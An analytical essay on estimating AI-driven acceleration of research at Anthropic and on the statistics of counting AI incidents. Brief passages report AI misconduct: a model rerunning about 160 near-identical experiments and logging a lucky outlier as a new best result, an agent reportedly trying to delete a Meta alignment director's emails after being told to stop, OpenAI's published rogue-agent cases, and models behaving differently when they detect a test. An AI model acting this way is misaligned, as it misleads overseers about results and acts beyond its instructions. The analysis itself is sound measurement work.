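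Anthropic reworded the threshold in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the new version, which is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. "Plausibly" is a much lower standard than the IPCC's formal assessment of confidence.

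### The bend of April 2026

Anthropic used to check for this danger with a set of research tasks, but Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds on all of them. So in April the company began tracking the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests and models link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ones.

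To test for acceleration, Anthropic took the best score of each of its record-setting models, fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Simple arithmetic can produce a range like this. Anthropic later put the old trend at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. If a line leaves the old trend at the breakpoint and passes through Mythos Preview, its slope is 13.6 + 5.8/t points a year, where t is the number of years from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview.

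| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |

One high score can give a modest or a very large ratio, depending on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend line. A single jump of 5.8 points, with no lasting change in growth, would give the same ratios.

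To check the result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This check is useful because errors at the end of a series easily look like acceleration. Still, Anthropic concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods. It worried most about the selection of benchmarks, few of which are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

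The published error bars probably understate how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range containing 95% of the results. But any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average of n items, the variance between selections of 0.8n items is σ²/(0.8n) − σ²/n, which is a quarter of the σ²/n that a fresh set of n items would give. The error bars would have to be twice as wide to reflect a fresh set of benchmarks, and Anthropic mentions no such correction.

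### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upward, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

The most direct evidence was that human researchers had made the advances behind the bend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. The company called this the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advances are confidential, though it gave external reviewers more detail. Unlike fingerprinting, interviews rely on people's judgement of how much help they had.

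Another reason was that Mythos Preview could not have caused its own high score, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it. Earlier models could still have helped, however, and the argument became less relevant once Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview in their own research in February.

Anthropic had also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces a selection bias, because it misses contributions that nobody noticed.

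The remaining reason, that productive researchers do not translate directly into faster progress, was the most disputed.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on its judgement that Mythos Preview was far from able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. In a survey of 18 staff, one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval for that share runs from nearly zero to 27%. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

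### From fourfold productivity to less than twofold progress

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. But Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, because progress also depends on having compute to test promising ideas. It calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift of about 40 times.

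*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, questions what the figure of 4 means. Taken literally, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers this very unlikely, but would expect much faster AI progress if it were true. Anthropic's calculation therefore either relies on an exaggerated survey figure or gives a result that is less reassuring than it sounds.

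A simple model shows what is at stake. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With compute unchanged, four times the labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If software normally supplies half of all progress and larger training runs supply the other half at an unchanged pace, overall progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore be right that a real fourfold gain does not double progress. But in this model, doubling overall progress requires tripling software progress, which takes about 7.4 times the labour, not 40 times. The disagreement is about how strongly progress depends on researchers' work, and Anthropic did not publish its estimate of that dependence.

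Surveys are weak evidence for the uplift itself. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the uplift from code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because AI makes it easy to produce long code.

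### Opus 4.7 and the summer models

The next evidence pointed to a jump rather than an acceleration. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. This score did not affect the slope ratio, because the series includes only record scores and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. The test therefore left out one of the best pieces of evidence against an acceleration. However, Opus models belong to a smaller class than Mythos models, so Opus 4.7 may reveal little about the best model Anthropic could build at the time.

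Later models stayed above the earlier trend line. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3), and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (interval 158.20 to 169.00). In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic interpreted this as a one-time level shift, meaning that its models had moved to a higher line but were improving no faster than before.

The two scores are almost identical, although Opus 5 came out in July. That fits slow growth, but the intervals are too wide to rule out fast growth. Each is as wide as eight to ten months of progress at the old rate, while two months at double that rate would add only 4.5 points.

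Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up then rose. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. These figures are not independent evidence, because they come from largely the same models. Frequent re-estimation also raises the risk of a false alarm.

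### METR's assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

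The public can check only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the question.

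The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, so the acceleration is statistically significant under METR's main method. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1, which would barely be an acceleration, to 2.9. The 95% interval does not include this uncertainty about the choice of method.

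Based partly on the redacted evidence, METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared this view. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than open-ended research. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

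When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, so part of the later rise would be only a correction. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor measure of real progress.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a further explanation in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year. The post, written after METR's report, argues that the acceleration of the whole frontier in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no bend in 2024, but they show one of similar size in late 2025, even in the public ECI. If nostalgebraist is right, an average over all developers already includes OpenAI's faster growth in the baseline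 period, which makes the later ratio smaller.

### Two readings of nearly the same points

Anthropic's level shift and METR's slope change predict nearly the same scores for the first months. The table shows how far above the old line a record-setting model should be under each explanation. The figures are calculated here from the published slopes, not taken from Anthropic or METR. The first column of predictions is for a jump of 5.8 points in April 2026. The second is for growth at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025. The third is for the same jump, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

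| Date | Jump only | Faster growth only | Jump and faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| April 2027 | 5.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| October 2027 | 5.8 | 24.5 | 18.7 |

In April, no test could have distinguished a jump alone from faster growth alone. By 1 September, their predictions differed by 5.4 points. The interval for Opus 5 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, and probably more if Anthropic still calculated its intervals in the same way. Anthropic's reading was therefore defensible with only a few models as evidence, especially since Opus 4.7 had matched the old trend.

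METR could also use scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a one-time jump in an otherwise steady pace, but the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models add less information than the same number of independent models would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them share their dates with public models and differ from those models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. Each pair may be two versions of the same trained model.

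The third explanation comes from dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the points quite well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the ratio is 1.69. The table's October values for this explanation and METR's differ by only 2 points, which is less than the error in a single score. METR's trend line can bend but not jump, so if there was a jump, the line counts part of it as faster growth. The evidence against a jump with no change in pace is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the pace has fully doubled.

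Scores for more models will distinguish these explanations, provided that Anthropic uses one version of the AECI for all of them. If there was only a single jump, new Mythos models would stay about 6 points above the old trend line. If growth has sped up, the gap would keep widening, and by April 2027 it would be more than 12 points larger than it would be after a single jump. New benchmarks that are hard enough for the latest models would make each score more precise, which would shorten the wait.

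Comparing models of the same class would also help. If Mythos scored higher mainly because it was larger, Opus models should continue to improve at the old pace. In dprkay's fit, recent Opus models are instead improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos models. This difference can't last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. Opus models may be improving faster because Anthropic can now train them on the outputs of Mythos models, which would give them a temporary boost.

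If analysts date older models by their release and newer ones by their first internal use, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in dating method. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. At the old rate, scores would rise by about 1.6 points in six weeks.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

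METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the faster growth began. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That removes one major alternative but does not show that AI was the cause. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

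The published interviews allow for causes other than AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, saying only that it was not AI.

Nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that Anthropic sped up in late 2025 for the same reason OpenAI did in 2024, by training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. This would explain why the frontier as a whole has not sped up fourfold, as one might expect after two doublings. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company expanded this training much later. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's growth should stay at its new rate. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, Anthropic's growth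 should keep accelerating, and other companies that rely on AI in their research should speed up too.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes less than half of it to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. METR's point about training compute does not cover this, because research compute is a separate input. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up. Applied to METR's 80%, that gives AI a share of 44%. The right figure depends on the question. Someone who asks what would have happened without AI might count the extra compute as an effect of AI, since the company would otherwise have had less reason to buy it.

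To test whether AI's contribution could be large enough, Cotra estimated how much it would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Algorithms and methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Discovering these improvements takes compute as well as labour, so researchers would need a speed-up of about 4 to 9 times, rising to roughly 10 as the easiest discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models, up from 4 for Mythos Preview in April. This is close to Cotra's estimate, which makes a doubling more plausible. But the 12 is again a self-report, and Anthropic's stated requirement of about 40 may rest on assumptions as reasonable as Cotra's.

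### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

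METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger.

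Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how one reads the rule. A ratio of 1.9 means that the pace of progress rose by 90%. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, or to less than 1.5 times on Tadepalli's estimate. Both figures fall short under the April explanation of the threshold, which counts only acceleration due to AI. Under the July wording, it may be enough that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible main cause. Cotra concludes from that wording and METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

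In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This implies that Anthropic did not yet consider the threshold met, whereas Cotra does.

The AECI can't settle this dispute, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above 2. A longer series wouldn't settle it either if the true ratio were very close to 2, since about half of all unbiased estimates would still fall below 2. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme. Waiting until an estimate is clearly above 2 would defeat that purpose, and 1.9 is close enough to act on.

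## Counting AI incidents

Faster progress at one company, or at all of them, would not by itself show that AI is doing more harm. People who argue that harm is increasing usually cite the number of recorded incidents. That number is harder to interpret than a test score because an analyst can give every model the same test, but an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it, reports it and adds it to a list.

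### Three ways for a count to rise

The recorded count is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × probability of being recorded.

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which incidents could occur. In this invented example, the count doubles for four different reasons.

| What changed | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
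|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| More use | 20 million | 100 | 20% | 400 |
| More dangerous AI | 10 million | 200 | 20% | 400 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 100 | 40% | 400 |
| Much more use of safer AI | 40 million | 50 | 20% | 400 |

If the factors grow at steady rates, their growth rates add up to the growth rate of the count, so readers cannot tell the cause from the shape of the curve. Epidemiologists have the same problem when confirmed infections rise, because more people may be ill or more may be taking tests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemiologists' methods to AI incidents and separates the same three factors.

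### How incidents enter the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, accepts news reports from anyone. Human editors decide whether a report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and they merge reports of the same event into one incident.

Deciding what counts as one incident is partly a matter of taste, and the choice can change the total enormously. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID lists the scandal as one incident, but an editor could defend counting each family. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that, after an update in December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised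 images an hour, which could be counted as one incident or as about 160,000 a day.

The rules for counting incidents have also changed. In December 2022, McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced the "variant" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. A variant is a repeat of a known incident, with the same system, causes and kind of harm. They expected generative AI to make the curve of incidents nearly vertical, and they meant variants to help editors cope. But if editors file repeats under an old incident, the count grows more slowly than the harm.

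Incident counts depend on staffing as much as on the rules. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a May presentation by the database's founder, credits one person, Daniel Atherton, as the editing team. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that 148 incidents were added between May and July. Some came from a deliberate search of local news in Kosovo, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Intake can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in reports in 2022 to limits on data collection.

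The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of editors to identify AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have. These models replaced older machine-learning methods in November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling its earlier entries to match. Relabelling removes false entries but can't restore incidents that the old method never collected.

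The OECD's monitor groups articles on an event for four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit or court ruling can therefore turn one harm into several entries. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

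MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's reports by cause, type and severity of harm, so it does not provide a third count. Its categories are useful for comparing kinds of incident, but a change in the model or its instructions could shift incidents between categories. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of the model against human experts on only 10 incidents.

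### Did incidents rise from 2024 to 2025?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the AIID's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a ratio of 1.55. To test whether chance could explain the difference, an analyst needs a model of how much such counts vary.

The simplest is the Poisson model, in which incidents happen independently at a constant average rate. The variance of the count then equals its mean, so a year with 233 expected incidents typically varies by √233, or about 15. For two counts, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of

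√(1/233 + 1/362) ≈ 0.084.

The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.32 to 1.83, which excludes 1, so under this model the rise is clearly more than noise.

AI incidents are not independent, however. A successful scam attracts imitators, a propaganda campaign produces dozens of fake videos, and a flaw in a popular model affects everyone who uses it. Suppose that 95 out of 100 causes lead to one incident each and the other 5 lead to 20 each. Most incidents look unconnected when they first appear, but the variance of the total is nearly 11 times its mean, an excess that statisticians call overdispersion.

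The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, which lets the underlying rate vary as well:

variance = μ + α·μ².

Here μ is the expected count and α is the square of the rate's relative variation. If μ is 300 and the rate typically varies by 17% from year to year, α is 0.03 and the variance is ten times the mean, which makes the standard error √10 times larger. The interval for the AIID's ratio then runs from 0.92 to 2.61, so the rise could be normal variation. The rise stops being significant at the 5% level once the variance exceeds about seven times the mean.

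Nobody knows the true ratio of variance to mean for monthly incident counts in the AIID. Abraham and colleagues found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on self-driving cars and deepfakes, but the figure for cars can't describe incidents. The AIID has between 0 and 4 car incidents a month, with an average of about 0.6, and counts in that range can't have a variance much above three times their mean. The figure for cars probably describes news reports, which come in bursts when one accident gets heavy coverage.

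The AIID's intake gives another rough estimate of the variance relative to the mean. Atherton's roundup of November 2025 covers 101 new incidents and the next one covers 108. Judging by the incident numbers, the following three months added 109, and the next batch was the 148 that included the Kosovo search. The variance of these four figures is about four times their mean. Applying that ratio to the yearly totals would give an interval from 1.12 to 2.15 and a significant rise. But four figures are compatible with a variance anywhere from just over the mean to 50 times the mean.

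An increase in recorded incidents over several years is well established. The yearly number stayed under 100 before 2022, and chance could explain a rise from that level to 362 only if the variance were more than 30 times the mean. An increase from 2024 to 2025 is likely but less certain.

Neither comparison shows which of the three factors grew. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. A uniform increase in scrutiny would raise reports of every kind of incident, yet Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. This suggests that scrutiny is not the only cause, unless journalists have also moved from one subject to another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks each theme's share of coverage, which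 corrects for overall growth in reporting but, again, not for changes in what editors find interesting.

### Storms that no ship met

Climate scientists have corrected a count of this kind for Atlantic tropical storms. The record begins in the nineteenth century and shows a marked increase. Satellites have detected nearly every storm since the mid-1960s, but in the early decades a storm that stayed at sea was recorded only if it came near a ship.

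In 2008, Gabriel Vecchi and Thomas Knutson estimated how many storms the ships had missed. They laid the paths of satellite-era storms over the recorded positions of ships in each earlier year. The share of modern storms that no ship would have met was their estimate of the share missing from that year's count. After they added the missing storms, the rise since 1878 was too small to distinguish from chance.

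Other evidence supported this conclusion. In 2010, Christopher Landsea and colleagues found that almost all of the increase in the raw record came from storms lasting two days or less, which ships were most likely to fail to record. Hurricanes that struck the US coast, which were hard to miss even in the nineteenth century, showed no comparable increase.

Ship positions were useful because they showed where people had been looking, whether or not they found a storm. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which news outlets the database's editors searched each year, in which languages, and for how many hours. An analyst could then work out how many recent incidents would have reached the database with the sources and staff of 2021. Incidents that only a local outlet in Kosovo had covered would not be counted. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

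Counts of self-driving car incidents can be checked directly because California requires companies that test the cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's car incidents since 2019. Collisions ranged from 0 to 22 a month, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to no more than 0.20, which was still not significant. Even though self-driving cars get heavy press coverage, the AIID's monthly count was almost useless as a guide to how many collisions happened.

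Aviation shows that much better recording is achievable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the regulator's database. Better reporting can raise a count by no more than a tenth when 91% of incidents are already recorded, but could multiply it by up to 20 when only 5% are.

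### Rates per use

The most direct way to correct for growing exposure is to divide the incident count by it. Mengesha and colleagues report that ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was even between those dates, the average number of weekly users was 2.6 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. The AIID's count rose 1.55-fold, so recorded incidents per user fell by about 40%.

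The number of chatbot users is a poor denominator, because chatbot users are not the people exposed to robotaxis or fake videos. By MIT's classification, about half of recent incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices. A useful rate would have to cover a narrower set of incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought help. By their estimate, these conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. But they calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates that OpenAI had published for its own models. The estimated improvement per conversation therefore comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models,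 which they applied to all other chatbots, and the incident databases had little influence on it.

Incident counts for self-driving cars are easier to adjust for use, because California also collects data on miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to growing use rather than growing danger. However, a decline that large would occur by chance 27% of the time, so they have not detected an improvement in safety.

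Deliberate attacks are the hardest incidents to express as a rate, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classified the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks as impossible to determine.

### Other corrections

When the sources stay fixed, an incident's chance of being recorded stays roughly constant. An analyst can search the same outlets with the same rules every year, or repeat the same survey question. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked companies about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025, and 8% reported at least one in each year. Among those companies, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that affected companies had more incidents but that the share of companies affected did not grow, which is a more specific finding than the AIID's total allows.

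Counting only severe events, such as deaths, also helps, because severe events are hard to miss in any year. But it shrinks the sample. If a tenth of the AIID's incidents were severe, the counts would be about 23 and 36. Even if the events were independent, the interval for the ratio of those counts would run from 0.93 to 2.64, about as wide as the interval for all incidents with tenfold overdispersion.

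The overlap between two databases can show how much each one misses. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database caught 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all incidents, there were 200/0.4, or 500, in total. Repeating the calculation each year would show whether the share is rising, as ship positions did for storms. The method assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. But the AIID and the OECD both depend on the news, so a widely covered incident tends to be in both and an ignored one in neither. The estimated total would therefore be too low.

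The most recent counts need a correction for late reports. Abraham and colleagues fitted a distribution to the reporting delays for self-driving car incidents, which implies that half surface within 17 days but 12% take more than a year. About 59% should have appeared after one month, so an analyst who has found 10 incidents from a month ago should expect a final count of about 17. This correction works only if the pattern of delays stays the same, and a new editor or a search of old news would change that pattern.

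Late additions have already changed the comparison of 2024 with 2025. Of the first 122 incidents that Atherton added between May and July 2026, 37 had happened in 2025, including six from the search in Kosovo, and only 4 in 2024. Adding these to Stanford HAI's totals raises the ratio of 2025 incidents to 2024 incidents from 1.55 to 1.68. The first comparison understated the rise in recorded incidents because the count for 2025 was less complete.

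### Breach reports in Japan

*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold, from at most 6.5 reports to 52.

Noise is very unlikely to explain the rise. Even with only one spring month as the baseline, the rise would be significant unless the variance were at least about 180 times the mean. People noticed these 16 days because they were extreme, but that selection effect can't produce an eightfold jump. Japanese law also requires companies to report such breaches, so the count depends less on press interest than the AIID's does.

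Large clusters could still account for part of the jump. When attackers break into a software supplier, hundreds of its customers may each have to file a report. If the average attack had led to 180 reports, the overdispersion would be large enough. The regulator could settle this by publishing the number of separate attacks. News of attacks may also have led companies to check their systems and find older intrusions, which would put months of breaches into one fortnight's reports.

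The rise in reports is real, but its cause is less certain. The regulator counted unauthorised access of every kind, and Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. To attribute the rise to AI, investigators would need to examine random samples of breaches from spring and autumn and compare how often attackers used AI in each.

### OpenAI's cases and other losses of control

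By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). If the cases had been spread evenly from January to mid-October, about 4 would have fallen in those two months, but at least 10 did. If the cases were independent, chance would put at least 10 in May and June about 0.2% of the time, and in some pair of neighbouring months about 2% of the time.

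The concentration is therefore probably not a coincidence, but it could have several causes. OpenAI may have been using a less reliable model in those months, which would mean the cases are not independent. It may have searched the logs from May and June more thoroughly, or still have been investigating later cases in October. The total can't support a claim about a trend, because no comparable figure exists for an earlier period. If OpenAI monitors more of its agents, it will find more cases even if the agents behave as before, and if it publishes fewer cases, the count will fall. A usable series would need a fixed definition of a case, the number of agent runs OpenAI checked, and the date of every case it found, published or not.

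Companies have reasons not to provide incident data. McGregor argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026) that a company's written record of harm can become evidence against it in court. A low count may therefore mean that companies followed legal advice not to record incidents, rather than that few occurred. California requires the largest developers to report losses of control to the state, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the law does not require anyone to publish the reports.

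There appears to be no public series that counts real-world losses of control consistently over time. The closest the AIID has is a group of 11 incidents entered from May to July 2026, which Atherton filed under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Most of those with published titles involve people misusing or tricking AI systems. In one clear loss of control, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta after she had told it to stop. That happened in February, so the date of entry is again a poor guide to the date of harm.

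With numbers this small, only a large increase is detectable. If one quarter has a single event, the next needs at least eight for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, assuming equal exposure, equal reporting and independent events. If the first quarter has none, the next needs at least six.

### What zero or one severe event can show

For the most severe harms, the count may be zero. If events are independent and the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ). This falls to 5% when μ is 3, so seeing none rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate at which more than three events would be expected. If a million agent runs produce no disaster, the rate is probably below three per million runs.

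Such a limit is less reassuring when use grows quickly. Suppose AI use has doubled every year for five years, at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, without a severe event. The total is 31 units, and if use doubles again, next year will add 32 more. The record is compatible with a risk close to zero, but also with about three expected severe events next year, and so with a 95% chance of at least one, even if AI becomes no more dangerous per use.

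After a single event, the 95% interval for the expected number of events runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range, so one event barely constrains the rate. But it can discredit a strong claim of safety. If a developer says that its system will fail badly once in a thousand years and it does so in the first year, either the claim was wrong or something with a probability of 0.1% has happened. The evidence is weaker if a hundred developers have made the same claim, because even if every claim is true, the chance that at least one of their systems fails in a given year is nearly 10%.

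One event can't show that the danger is growing, even if it follows years without one. In the example above, more than half of all use took place in the fifth year, so a first event would most likely happen that year even if the risk per use had never changed. Near misses are more frequent and would give an earlier indication if companies recorded them consistently. For harms that society can't tolerate even once, the warning has to come from other evidence, such as laboratory tests of what models can do.

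## Dangerous capabilities and the standard of proof

Governments and AI companies test models for the abilities that a severe attack would require, so that they can respond before one happens. The longest series of these tests cover hacking, while biology has fewer repeated measurements. Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead, because the model may act differently if it detects signs of a test.

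### The trend in hacking ability

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the older eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks as an upper bound, so growth may already have been faster. The British ministers treated it as an ordinary estimate when they contrasted it with the newer figure of four months, so they may have exaggerated the speed-up.

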